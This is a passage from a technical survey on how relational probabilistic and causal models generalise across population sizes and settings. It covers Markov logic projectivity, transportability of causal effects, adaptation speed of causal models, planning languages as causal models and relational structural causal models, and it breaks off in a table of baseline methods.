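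Poole, Buchman and colleagues (2014) prove a limit on simple Markov logic networks that link a variable to every member of a population in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling*. For every choice of weights, the variable's probability either does not depend on the population's size or tends to 0 or 1 as the population grows. They compare this result with data from MovieLens, a film-rating site, by plotting the probability that a user is between 25 and 45 years old against the number of films the user has rated. One would expect the two to be related, but not that enough ratings would make a user's age group certain. A simple formula that links age to each rated film therefore has the wrong form, whatever its weight.

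More flexible rules can be even less reliable. Poole and colleagues consider scores that also depend on the square of the population size n, such as 0.01n² − n + 16 and −0.01n² − 0.2n + 8. For populations up to 50, the two give nearly the same probabilities, including exactly 0.5 at n = 20, so data from populations of that size could hardly distinguish them. At n = 100, however, the first gives a probability of almost 1 and the second almost 0.

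Sometimes a probability should depend on the population's size. *Towards Completely Lifted Search-based Probabilistic Inference* (2011) cites an example by Poole about a person who fits the description of a criminal. Suppose the criminal certainly fits it and each innocent person fits it with probability 1/1,000. Without other evidence, someone who fits is guilty with probability 0.5 in a town of 1,000 people and about 0.01 in a city of 100,000.

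### Projective models

A model is projective if its predictions about a group of objects stay the same however many other objects exist. Jaeger and Schulte connected first-order models to this idea from statistics. Their example is a prediction about 100 members of a Facebook group, which should not change just because another 1,000 people have joined Facebook.

Reading a model's rules can be enough to show that it is projective. A ProbLog program is projective if every variable in each rule's condition also occurs in that rule's conclusion. The rule `asthma(X) :- smokes(X)` meets this requirement because both sides contain only X. A rule that X smokes if some friend Y smokes and influences X does not, because Y occurs only in the condition. A Markov logic network is projective if any two atoms in the same formula contain exactly the same variables. "Smoking causes cancer" meets this requirement,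 but the rule about friends does not.

To answer a question about five people with a projective model, a program has to ground the model only for those five, and it doesn't need to know how large the population is. A learner can also fit the model to a random sample of objects and the relations among them, as if the sample were the whole population. This does not hold for a sample collected by following links from friend to friend, because well-connected people are more likely to be included.

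In return, the modeller gives up many natural dependencies. For example, a person's chance of having flu cannot rise with the number of other people who have it. Jaeger and Schulte could not say whether any practically important models satisfy their condition for Markov logic. The conditions for ProbLog are less restrictive. They allow the properties of two objects to affect whether a link exists between them, so smokers can be more likely to befriend other smokers, but they do not allow the link to affect the properties.

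In *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, Koponen (2025) describes a similar trade-off between directed models, in which influence runs one way, and undirected ones like Markov logic. Researchers have proved for many directed models that probabilities converge as the population grows, so results from one large population are approximately right for larger ones. In some Markov logic networks, the learned weights have almost no influence on certain events in a large population. But Markov logic can express that people's chances of having flu depend on one another, whereas the directed models she studies cannot do this with only a predicate for flu.

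### Scaled weights and averages

One way to correct a rule for population size is to divide its weight by the population. If the 0.5 per ill pupil came from schools with 20 pupils, the weight becomes 10/n in a school with n pupils, and the score is −2 plus 10 times the share of pupils who are ill. Predictions for schools of 20 stay the same, and the chance of closing with 10 ill pupils out of 1,000 falls from 0.95 to 0.13. *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) adjusts Markov logic weights to the size of the domain. On the friends-and-smokers benchmark, the adjusted weights gave significantly more accurate predictions than existing methods when the test population differed in size from the training population.

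*Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks* (2021) shows that in relational logistic regression, scaled weights transparently determine what happens in large populations, and gives two examples where this fails for Markov logic. Jaeger and Schulte found a more basic obstacle to scaling. Suppose the only formula is "X is talkative and X phones Y", with weight 1, and consider two people who phone neither each other nor themselves. If nobody else exists, the formula is false for both whatever its weight, so each is talkative with probability 0.5. Adding a third person they might phone raises this probability to 0.65, which no choice of weight in the two-person model can reproduce.

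A modeller can also put the average into the rule, as in the RDDL example about computers. *Probabilities of the Third Type* (2022) develops a language for such models, in which a probability can depend on a relative frequency, such as the share of mosquitoes that carry a disease. Averages and scaled weights both lose the effect of absolute numbers. Ten cases of measles are alarming in a school of any size, but in a school of 1,000 pupils they have little effect under a rule based on shares.

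*Relational Marginal Problems* (2017) instead estimates frequencies from one population and looks for a distribution with the same frequencies in a population of another size. The weights may differ for each size, so the modeller reuses the frequencies rather than the weights. It may be impossible to match those frequencies in the new population. For example, if exactly one of two people smokes, every pair differs in smoking, but among three people at least two must both smoke or both not smoke.

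All these methods assume that something stays constant between sizes. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for rules that add up weighted measurements of patterns. With a suitable normalisation, the learned weights can be reused at a new size without losing accuracy, as long as the true relationship has the same weights at every size. Testing that condition requires data from more than one size. Poole and colleagues recommend plotting the observed probability against population size before fitting anything, and ruling out every type of model that makes implausible predictions for large populations.

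## Structural causal models and reuse of mechanisms

A rule learned in small schools can fail in a large one. A model can also fail when its variables stay the same but circumstances change, for example when doctors start recommending a drug to more patients. A structural causal model (SCM) shows which parts of a description should still hold after such a change and which need to be measured again.

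### Thirty-five numbers instead of a million

Ten true-or-false variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of values. A table with a probability for each combination needs 1,023 numbers, since the last one follows from the others. But suppose there is an order of the variables in which each depends directly on at most two earlier ones, its parents. The first variable then needs one number, the second needs two, and each of the other eight needs four, one for each combination of its parents' values. That makes 1 + 2 + 32 = 35 numbers. The probability of any combination is a product of ten factors,

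P(x₁, …, x₁₀) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) · … · P(x₁₀ | parents of x₁₀)

When the parents are the direct causes, this product is the causal factorisation, and each factor describes one mechanism.

The saving so far comes from the sparse graph, and a Bayesian network has it even if its arrows have no causal meaning. In an SCM, according to Geffner, compactness comes from the language and semantics of interventions. An intervention can leave each of the ten variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible interventions, including the one that sets nothing. Each has its own probability distribution over the variables it leaves alone, and separate tables for all of them would take 989,527 numbers. If the unobserved variables are independent of one another, the same 35 numbers are enough for all these distributions, because an intervention only removes the factors of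 the variables it sets and fixes their values in the other factors.

Some causal questions require more than the 35 numbers. For example, determining whether a particular patient who recovered would also have recovered without the drug requires the functions themselves and the distribution of the unobserved factors.

### Two short models of the same hospital

A factorisation can be short without its pieces staying the same when circumstances change. In the earlier example of patients who may take a drug on a doctor's advice, the causal order, advice → drug → recovery, takes five numbers to specify. The reverse order also takes five numbers and gives exactly the same probability for every combination of values.

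*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) uses such a chain to show that a graph can fit the statistics without being causal. The chain and its reverse both imply that advice and recovery are independent once we know whether the patient took the drug, so no amount of data from this one hospital can show which direction is right.

Now consider a second hospital, where doctors advise 80% of patients to take the drug and everything else works the same way.

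| Order | Factor | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | P(advice) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| | P(drug), with advice | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | P(drug), without advice | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | P(recovery), with drug | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| | P(recovery), without drug | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reverse | P(recovery) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| | P(drug), if recovered | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| | P(drug), if not recovered | 0.20 | 0.42 |
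| | P(advice), with drug | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| | P(advice), without drug | 0.10 | 0.31 |

A researcher who moves to the second hospital has to re-estimate one number in the causal model, whereas all five numbers in the reverse model are wrong. The reverse model also gives the wrong answer about interventions. It treats recovery as a cause of taking the drug, so it predicts that forcing everyone to take the drug would leave the recovery rate at 50%, when the true rate would be 80%.

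The length of a model can sometimes indicate causal direction. For Russell's burglar alarm, which either a burglar or an earthquake can set off, the causal order takes six numbers and an order that starts from the alarm takes seven. Length is more informative when we count it over several settings. For ten hospitals that differ only in how often doctors give advice, the causal order needs 10 + 4 = 14 numbers and the reverse order needs 50. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) builds a selection rule on this idea and tests it on synthetic data from several environments. Choosing the model that fit best gave either the true number of mechanisms or more. Choosing the model with the smallest combined length of the model and the data encoded with it gave a simpler model that reused a few mechanisms across environments and still explained the data well.

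### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, and the two countries have different distributions of altitude. The physical process that makes high places cold is the same in both, so the distribution of temperature given altitude should carry over almost unchanged. The distribution of altitude given temperature should change more, because it also depends on how many high places a country has.

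They generalise this into the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing some mechanisms gives no information about another. Schölkopf and colleagues trace the first part to the economists Trygve Haavelmo and Herbert Simon, and it is the autonomy that Pearl assumes for the functions of an SCM. The second part is defined in terms of compression, as the condition that knowing the shortest description of one mechanism does not help to shorten the description of another.

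The copies of a first-order rule are far from independent by that definition. Anyone who knows the ProbLog rule for one person's asthma knows it for everyone's, and a first-order language removes this redundancy. The principle fits first-order models only if we count the rule as one mechanism, however many people it applies to.

If mechanisms are independent, a change in circumstances can affect one and leave the rest unchanged. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that this usually happens. Schölkopf and colleagues write that small changes in a distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" in the causal factorisation. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) presents this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling, since a learner has to adapt only part of the model.

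The hypothesis that shifts are sparse is empirical and may not hold. A new hospital may have different doctors, sicker patients and another version of the drug, so several mechanisms may change at once. Some methods assume sparse shifts. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, uses a prior that gives each mechanism a small expected probability of having changed in any new population. Good results from such a model do not independently confirm that shifts are sparse, because the model already assumes it.

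Even when only one mechanism changes, a predictor trained on the old data may or may not remain accurate. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes two standard cases. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the outcome depends on them as before. In label shift, the distribution of the outcome changes but the inputs depend on it as before. As an example of label shift, suppose that flu causes fever in 80% of cases, that 5% of people without flu have a fever, and that a doctor predicts flu from fever. If 1% of people have flu, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.14. In an epidemic with 10% infected, the probability is 0.64. The mechanism from flu to fever has not changed, but the doctor's prediction has to change because it infers the cause from the effect. With the causal factorisation, the doctor can update the share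 of infected people and recompute the prediction by Bayes' rule.

### Transporting an effect from one city to another

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, ask when a causal effect measured in one population can be used in another where nobody can run an experiment. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older on average. Write P for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York, with x for the treatment, y for the outcome and z for the age group. The derivation has three steps:

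1. Split New York's result by age: P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | do(x)), summing over the age groups z. This is always true.
2. Assume that people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. Then P(y | do(x), z), which the trial measured, can replace P*(y | do(x), z).
3. The treatment does not change anyone's age, so P*(z | do(x)) is just P*(z), the share of each age group in New York.

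The result is the simplest transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's population statistics. The formula holds for both treated and untreated people, so it also holds for the difference between them. Suppose the treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.3 among younger people and by 0.6 among older people. In a city where half the people are older, the average effect is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. In a city where 80% are older, it is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54.

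The result depends on the assumption made in the second step. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra marker pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. In the example, a marker points at age but none points at the outcome, because the outcome's mechanism is assumed to be the same in both cities.

#### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

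Suppose that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills are correlated with age but do not affect the outcome. In Los Angeles, half the people are older, and 80% of the older and 20% of the younger people have good skills. The trial then finds an effect of 0.54 among people with good skills and 0.36 among the rest. In New York, the age distribution is the same but people learn earlier, so 60% of the younger people and 70% of the whole population have good skills. Weighting the two effects by skill gives 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.36 ≈ 0.49. The true effect in New York is still 0.45, because the age distribution is the same, so the researchers should have used the Los Angeles figure without reweighting it.

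If the skills had differed because New Yorkers were older, the unadjusted figure would have been wrong. The researchers cannot tell whether this is so from statistics on treatment, outcome and skills, because every distribution that fits the diagram with skills also fits the diagram with age. They need to know why the populations differ.

Other differences lead to other answers:

- If the cities differ only in who usually receives the treatment, the effect carries over unchanged, because randomisation removed that influence from the trial.
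- If z is a biomarker that the treatment itself alters, the third step fails. In the case Pearl and Bareinboim work out, the right weights are P*(z | x), the frequencies of the biomarker among New Yorkers who do and do not take the treatment.
- If the mechanism of the outcome may differ and a hidden factor affects both treatment and outcome, the effect cannot be transported at all. Without the hidden factor, ordinary observation in New York would be enough, and the trial would be unnecessary.

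The 2011 paper gave sufficient conditions for transport but did not settle every diagram. *Transportability of Causal Effects* gave a necessary and sufficient condition, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) treats arbitrary selection diagrams. These procedures require a person to write down the assumptions first. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. A selection diagram can't make an assumption true, but it lets critics see which missing marker to dispute.

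### Do causal models adapt faster?

If shifts are sparse, a learner with the right causal structure should need fewer examples after a change. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two variables, A and B, each with ten possible values, where A causes B. One model used the causal order and the other the reverse, and both fitted the training data equally well. The researchers then changed the distribution of A and trained both models on new examples.

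The causal model should adapt faster because it has fewer parameters to re-estimate. It has to re-estimate only the distribution of A, which has 9 free parameters, whereas the reverse model has to re-estimate the distributions of B and of A given B, which have 99 in total. In 10,000 runs, the causal model typically did adapt faster. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually disappeared, since both models can represent the new distribution. Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed using speed of adaptation to discover which variable is the cause.

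In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) found that the number of parameters that must change does not fully explain how fast a model adapts. The models learn by gradient descent, and the standard bounds for that method depend on the squared distance the parameters must travel, not on how many must change. For variables with K values, they proved that after a change in the cause, this distance is at least K times greater for the reverse model than for the causal one. After a change in the effect, either model can have the shorter distance.

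In their experiments, changing the effect meant giving B a new distribution that no longer depended on A. The causal model's whole table for B given A then has to change, as do both of the reverse model's tables.

| Variables | After a change in the cause | After a change in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 values, tables drawn uniformly | causal model clearly faster | reverse model faster |
| 20 values, sparse tables | causal model slightly faster | no consistent winner |
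| Normal, 10 dimensions | causal model slightly faster | same speed |

The first row uses Bengio and colleagues' method of generating tables, which tends to make the distribution of the effect more even than that of the cause, so ordinary data contain traces of the causal direction. The sparse tables remove that asymmetry and, with it, most of the causal model's lead. Le Priol and colleagues conclude that their counterexamples falsify the hypothesis that the causal model always adapts fastest. With an even mixture of changes to cause and effect, the causal model was still faster on average in the first setting. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as sex, to the two variables and finds similarly mixed results. The causal model starts closer to its target after some interventions, but the reverse model converges faster after a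 large enough change in the effect.

#### More variables

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) used larger synthetic worlds, with 10 and 20 variables rather than two. Every model had one small neural network per variable, and the models differed mainly in which other variables each network took as input: all of them, only the direct causes, only the direct effects, or both causes and effects. The task was to predict each variable from the others after an intervention that was new to the model.

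With few training examples, the networks restricted to causes predicted better than those given every variable, and the gap was wider when the graph was sparse or had more variables. But the networks given both causes and effects had the best average score, because an effect helps to predict its cause as long as nobody intervenes on the effect. With 1,000 training examples, all the models had similar averages. However, when an intervention set a variable, the models that used effects to make predictions could go badly wrong in predicting that variable's causes, while the causal models stayed accurate.

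When the models could also learn from a few examples after the intervention, all those with some built-in structure adapted much faster than those without, but the causal ones were only slightly faster than the other structured ones. Much of the speed therefore came from having few inputs, and the causal direction mattered more for avoiding rare, severe errors. The researchers gave every model the right variables from the start and tested only synthetic worlds without hidden common causes.

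*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports the same trade-off in a case study on lung cancer. A model that used smoking, diet and lung volume predicted slightly better in data like its training data, but a model that used only smoking and diet did better for a randomised trial. Including lung volume distorts the estimated effect of smoking.

### The same mechanism with different inputs

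All these tests keep each mechanism attached to its own variable. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, consider mechanisms that reappear elsewhere. In their example, where all variables are digits, the label is X₁ − X₂ (modulo 10) with an occasional random error in the source data, and X₃ − X₂ in the target data. No selection of the three inputs has the same statistical relation to the label in both, and earlier transport theory does not cover the case because the label has different causes. But the subtraction is the same, and a learner given this fact can learn it from the source and use X₃ in place of X₁, without any target examples. An action schema similarly applies one rule to new objects.

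If the correct assignment of inputs is unknown, the learner can build a predictor for every possible assignment, at most 98 in this example, and use a small sample of target data to pick the best. It can also chain mechanisms together. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested this on Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two digits. The source data contained operations such as addition, minimum, maximum and remainder, but none that computed a common divisor. With about 20 target examples, their method was practically as accurate as one given the true structure. A learner that used only target data was still measurably less accurate after 1,000 examples.

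The method does not help when the source lacks a required mechanism. In a simulation whose last step was a multiplication missing from the source, it did no better than learning from target data alone. Learners that pooled source and target data did much worse because they learned the wrong rule for that step.

The guarantee also depends on the length of the chain, which depends on the available mechanisms. For numbers with 1,000 possible values, a chain built with subtraction takes about 3,000 steps, while one built with remainders takes about 30. The number of target examples required by the theory grows roughly with the cube of that length, so finding the first chain is infeasible, but finding the second may be feasible. A short description speeds up learning here only because the source happens to contain the mechanisms needed to write it.

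### Planning languages as causal languages

An action schema is also a mechanism that stays the same across situations, and Bonet and Geffner argue in their 2022 paper that planning languages have always encoded causal models. They say that such languages can express questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, the three levels of Pearl's causal "ladder". In the three-cell Delivery world, suppose an agent doesn't know whether package p1 is in c2 or c3. It walks to c2, tries to pick up p1 and succeeds. It can infer that p1 was in c2, and therefore that it would have failed if it had walked on to c3 and tried there instead.

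The order of interventions matters in planning. An agent in c2 that holds package p1 can drop it and then move to c1, which leaves the package in c2. If the agent moves first and then drops it, the package ends up in c1. In an SCM, by contrast, do(X = 1) and do(W = 0) replace two different functions, and the resulting model is the same in either order. Bonet and Geffner therefore say that SCMs need time-indexed variables to express interventions that do not commute.

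#### Turning a planning problem into an SCM

With time indices, a planning problem can be written as an SCM. Bonet and Geffner sketch the translation in a footnote:

1. Give every ground atom one variable for each time step.
2. Treat the atoms at time 0 and the action at each step as exogenous, meaning that the model does not explain them. A probability distribution over the atoms at time 0 represents uncertainty about the initial situation.
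3. Let a function compute each later atom from the atoms and the action one step earlier.

For the atom hold(p1) in Delivery, the function is:

```
hold(p1) at t+1 =
  true,   if the action at t is pick(p1, x), and
          agent-at(x), at(p1, x) and freehand are true at t
  false,  if the action at t is drop(p1, x), and
          agent-at(x) and hold(p1) are true at t
  hold(p1) at t,  otherwise
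```

The last line is the usual STRIPS convention. The conditions inside the function are needed because an SCM function must return a value in every case, whereas a planner never applies an action whose preconditions are false. Here, an impossible pick changes nothing. Bonet and Geffner describe this as replacing preconditions and effects with conditional effects, a standard feature of modern planning languages.

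An agent that acts in this model sets the action variables and leaves the other functions unchanged. An SCM also allows do(hold(p1) = true), which would put the package in the agent's hand from any distance. Schölkopf and colleagues remark that a causal model should, strictly, come with a list of possible interventions. Planning schemas supply such a list, with the conditions under which each intervention can happen.

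SCMs have a theory for estimating effects from data when there are hidden factors, and for transporting those effects between populations. STRIPS has no counterpart, since its actions are deterministic and its users normally write down the effects instead of estimating them. The translation shows that the two formalisms can describe the same deterministic world, but it doesn't by itself give planners the transport formula. They would still have to specify which mechanisms differ between two worlds and which unobserved factors affect several atoms at once.

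Bonet and Geffner wrote the paper for a causal representation learning workshop, which rejected it. Their aims included showing that SCMs are one of several languages for causal models and defending the distinction between languages and encodings. In a footnote, they say they don't know whether the reviewers agreed with these points or found them irrelevant or vacuous.

Their more serious objection is that SCMs are propositional. Translating a ten-step plan for two packages in three cells produces 120 functions, one for each of the 12 atoms at each step. For ten packages on a 10 × 10 grid, a ten-step plan needs 11,110 functions. Nearly all of them are copies that differ only in the names of packages, cells and steps. A basic SCM, without one of the newer relational extensions, cannot replace them with a few rules that contain variables.

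## Causal models over varying sets of objects

The problem of copied functions arises even without time steps. Suppose a causal graph of a road junction has five nodes, which represent what the one signal shows, whether each of two pedestrians crosses and whether each of two cars brakes. To use this graph for a junction with three cars, a person would have to add by hand a node for the third car, arrows for its influences and a function to compute whether it brakes.

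Researchers often avoid the problem by modelling one typical individual and treating everyone in the population as an independent copy. This fails when individuals affect one another. In an example by Ejaz and Bareinboim, 100 students form 50 pairs of friends, and tutoring raises a student's chance of a high grade from 30% to 70%, but only if the friend is tutored too. Tutoring everyone raises the share of high grades by 40 percentage points, while tutoring one student in each pair has no effect. A single-student model that correctly predicts the 40-point gain from tutoring everyone also predicts a 20-point gain from tutoring one student in each pair. A model fitted to data can get both policies wrong. If a random 20% of students are tutored, only one tutored student in five has a tutored friend, so the estimated effect is 8 points. The model then predicts a gain of 8 points from tutoring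 everyone and 4 from tutoring half.

### Earlier relational models

*Learning Causal Models of Relational Domains* (Maier, Taylor and colleagues, 2010) shows the problems with putting a database with several kinds of objects into a single table. Suppose that every paper is about one of two topics and cites only papers on the same topic. In a table of citing pairs, the topics always match, so a program might conclude that one paper's topic influences the other's, when the two topics determine whether there is a citation. A table with one row per author also has no column for how many authors each paper has, which may influence several of the paper's properties.

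The relational PC algorithm works directly on the database. It tests which properties of related objects are statistically independent and uses the results to infer causal links, along with their directions where the data determine them. It also treats whether a relation exists as a variable. It can summarise a group of related objects only by their number or by the most common value of a property. *A Sound and Complete Algorithm for Learning Causal Models from Relational Data* (2013) presents a successor and proves that it finds everything such tests can reveal, provided there are no hidden common causes.

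Salimi, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Relational Learning*, assume that a person already knows the causal structure and writes it down as rules with variables. One of their rules for a database of conference papers is:

```
Score[S] ⇐ Prestige[A]  WHERE Author(A, S)
```

A single rule can express that the prestige of an author's institution may influence the review score of any paper by that author. When the program grounds the rule, a paper by Bob and Eva gets two such causes and a paper by Eva alone gets one. All papers share the same function, and a summary such as the average, which the analyst has to know in advance, turns any number of authors into a fixed number of inputs. With these rules, an analyst can separate the effect of an author's own prestige from that of the co-authors' prestige. On synthetic data, the method recovered the true effects, while an analysis that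 ignored the relations did not.

The hierarchical causal models that Weinstein and Blei proposed in 2024 cover nested data, such as pupils within schools. They can identify some effects despite hidden factors. For example, if a school's budget affects all its pupils but is unrecorded, comparing pupils within one school holds the budget constant. *Scalable and Versatile Identification for Hierarchical Structural Causal Models* (2026) applies such models to Project STAR, an experiment on class sizes in Tennessee schools, where they did better than flat models. *Hierarchical Causal Structure Learning* (2025) learns the causal arrows from nested data and applies this method to winter wheat yields. Some relations, such as friendships between pupils of different schools, do not fit a nested structure.

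These methods share functions between objects, as a first-order language does. But Ejaz and Bareinboim argue that the methods can answer questions only about the collection of objects the data came from, so data from one junction could not answer a question about another.

### One mechanism per attribute

Ejaz and Bareinboim's relational SCM separates what all junctions share from what is particular to one, much as PDDL separates a domain from its instances. A relational schema lists the types of object, the relations and the attributes. In their traffic example, a signal can control a pedestrian or a car, a pedestrian can be in a car's path, and each object has one yes-or-no attribute. A relational skeleton lists the objects and relations of one scene. The model itself contains one mechanism per attribute:

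```
walk(s)  = noise(s)
cross(p) = noise(p) XOR (every signal that controls p shows "walk")
brake(c) = noise(c) XOR (some signal that controls c shows "walk"
                         OR some pedestrian in c's path crosses)
```

XOR (exclusive OR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so a true noise term reverses the outcome. The noise terms are true with probability 0.3 for signals, 0.4 for pedestrians and 0.2 for cars. A car therefore brakes with probability 0.8 if it has a reason to and 0.2 if it does not.

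"Every" and "some" are aggregators, as are the count, the average and the majority. An aggregator reduces any number of values to one and ignores their order. A function in a basic SCM takes a fixed number of inputs, whereas these mechanisms work for a car with no signal or with five. Sometimes a mechanism must combine each object's attributes before aggregating. In an extended version of the example, a driver brakes if some pedestrian is visible and is either crossing or looking alert. "Some pedestrian is visible and some pedestrian is crossing" is a different rule, because it is also true when one pedestrian waits in plain sight while another crosses behind a van.

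In scene A, signal s1 controls both pedestrians and car c1 but not car c2. Both pedestrians are in the path of c1, and only p2 is in the path of c2. Grounding the three mechanisms gives five functions:

```
walk(s1)  = noise(s1)
cross(p1) = noise(p1) XOR walk(s1)
cross(p2) = noise(p2) XOR walk(s1)
brake(c1) = noise(c1) XOR (walk(s1) OR cross(p1) OR cross(p2))
brake(c2) = noise(c2) XOR cross(p2)
```

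A scene with 10 signals, 20 pedestrians and 20 cars would have 50 functions, all from the same three mechanisms.

The ground model is an ordinary SCM, so interventions work as before. If a police officer waves p1 across, c1 brakes with probability 0.8. If the officer holds p1 back, c1 still has a reason to brake if the signal shows "walk" or p2 crosses, which has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Its overall probability of braking is then 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 ≈ 0.55. So p1's crossing raises c1's chance of braking by about 0.25. p2's crossing raises c2's chance by 0.6, because c2 has nothing else to brake for, and p1 has no effect on c2. A model with one variable for "the pedestrian" and one for "the car" can give only one number for these three effects.

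*Lifted Causal Inference in Relational Domains* (2024) extends lifted inference from probabilistic models to interventions, which greatly speeds up the calculation of their effects.

### Two models that agree until a car has two signals

Suppose a learner who does not know the true mechanisms has unlimited data from scene A and wants to make predictions for scene C, a larger junction where two signals control car c1. In the model above, a car reacts if at least one of the signals controlling it shows "walk". In a rival model, it reacts if an odd number of them do (exclusive OR). The two rules are the same for a single signal, and no car in scene A has more than one, so the models give identical probabilities for everything in scene A.

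In scene C, both signals may show "walk" while no pedestrian crosses. The OR is then true and the exclusive OR is false, so car c1 brakes with probability 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

Both models apply one mechanism per attribute to every car, and the two rules are equally long, so neither the shared first-order form nor brevity determines the answer. Learners of planning domains made the same kind of mistake when they trained on grids with only two cells.

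Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that for any model and any set of source scenes, there is a rival model that gives the same probabilities in every source scene but different ones in the target scene, provided the target's arrangement of objects is new. Their proof uses a first-order formula that describes the target scene completely, object by object, and lets one mechanism behave differently wherever the formula is true. The construction resembles Goodman's "grue". Such a rule is much longer than the one it replaces, so a preference for short descriptions would normally rule it out, but that preference doesn't help to choose between OR and exclusive OR.

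The theorem concerns prediction without interventions, and it holds even if there are no hidden common causes. It also applies to graph neural networks, which share parameters between objects in a similar way. These networks can still generalise in practice, but Ejaz and Bareinboim argue that they then rely on further assumptions, such as smoothness.

Observing the target scene would show how c1 responds to its two signals, but not what happens under interventions. A second theorem covers schemas in which some type of object has at least two attributes. Any model of a scene then has a rival with the same observational probabilities but different effects for some intervention. In the rival, the mechanism for one attribute computes the value that the object's other attribute would have without intervention, and changes its behaviour if the actual value differs. A similar result was already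 known for basic SCMs, but it did not settle the relational case, because there the rival must use the same mechanism for all objects of a type.

### Copying a probability from one scene to another

To get round these results, a person has to supply assumptions as a relational causal graph. It has a node for each attribute, such as "car brakes", and arrows for direct influences. Each arrow between attributes of different objects is labelled with the relation under which the influence exists and, if the person knows it, the aggregator. Dashed double arrows mark hidden common causes. The graph doesn't specify the probabilities, which are estimated from data.

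Theorem 4.3 gives conditions under which a learner may copy a conditional probability from one scene to another. An attribute of an object in the new scene, such as whether a particular car brakes, has the same probability given its direct causes as that attribute of a same-type object in a source scene if two conditions hold. First, neither object's attribute may share a hidden cause with another variable. Second, every combination of values that the direct causes can take in the new scene must also be possible for the source object. The probabilities match because the same function determines the attribute for both objects and the noise has the same distribution.

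Car c2 in scene C has one signal, s2, and two pedestrians in its path, p2 and p3. A learner with data only from scene A can find out how strongly the pedestrians affect it:

1. The signal influences both the car and the pedestrians, so the learner has to average over the signal's states, a method called back-door adjustment: P(c2 brakes | do(p2 and p3 wait)) = Σ P(c2 brakes | s2 = w, p2 and p3 wait) · P(s2 = w), summing over the two states w.
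2. Car c1 in scene A also has one signal and two pedestrians, so the theorem allows the learner to use its probabilities. With both pedestrians waiting, c1 brakes with probability 0.8 if the signal shows "walk" and 0.2 otherwise. The signal shows "walk" with probability 0.3.
3. The result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If both pedestrians cross, the same steps give 0.8, so their crossing raises the chance of braking by 0.42.

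Car c1 has two signals in scene C, so it has no counterpart in scene A if the graph leaves open how signals combine. If the graph includes the aggregator "some signal shows 'walk'", the two signals reduce to a single yes-or-no input, which c1 also has in scene A. The answer is then 0.8, because the exclusive-OR model contradicts the graph. The person who drew the graph supplies the assumption that excludes this model, just as a person has to state which mechanisms differ between cities before transporting an effect, and the data from scene A cannot test it. Rules about school closures that fit village schools failed in large schools for a similar reason, because small schools provide no data on how the effects of many ill pupils combine.

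STRIPS learners avoid this difficulty because an action schema can mention only a fixed number of objects. For the same reason, a plain STRIPS schema cannot represent a driver who reacts to however many signals are present.

### Training on one scene and testing on another

Ejaz and Bareinboim also turn the theory into a learning method, the relational neural causal model. It has one small neural network per attribute and applies that network to every object of the right type. The graph determines the inputs, so the network for cars receives the states of the signals that control the car and of the pedestrians in its path. To check whether the data and graph determine the answer to a question, the algorithm fits the model twice, once making the answer as low as the data allow and once as high. If the two answers match, the question has a definite answer. The proof that this works assumes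 that attributes have finitely many values, that the number of related objects is limited, and that different objects share no hidden common causes.

They tested the method on simulated versions of scene A, scene C and a third scene, B. Randomly generated functions that respected the graph took the place of the OR rules. Each source scene supplied 10,000 samples, and the researchers repeated everything with 10 random seeds. The task was to estimate, for each of the three cars in scene C, how likely it is to brake if all the pedestrians in its path cross. The researchers left the aggregators out of the graph to make the task harder, so the networks had to work from counts of signals and pedestrians in each state. They compared the method with five others:

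| Method | Training data | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| NCM-X | every combination of a signal, a pedestrian and a car | all relations |
| NCM-J | only combinations whose members are all related | how many objects affect a car |
| REL-MLP | each car with counts of its signals and pedestrians | causal adjustment |
| REL-MLP + DEG | the same, but estimates use only cars with equally many signals and pedestrians | causal adjustment |
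| NCM\* | the target scene, with its own causal graph | sharing between objects |

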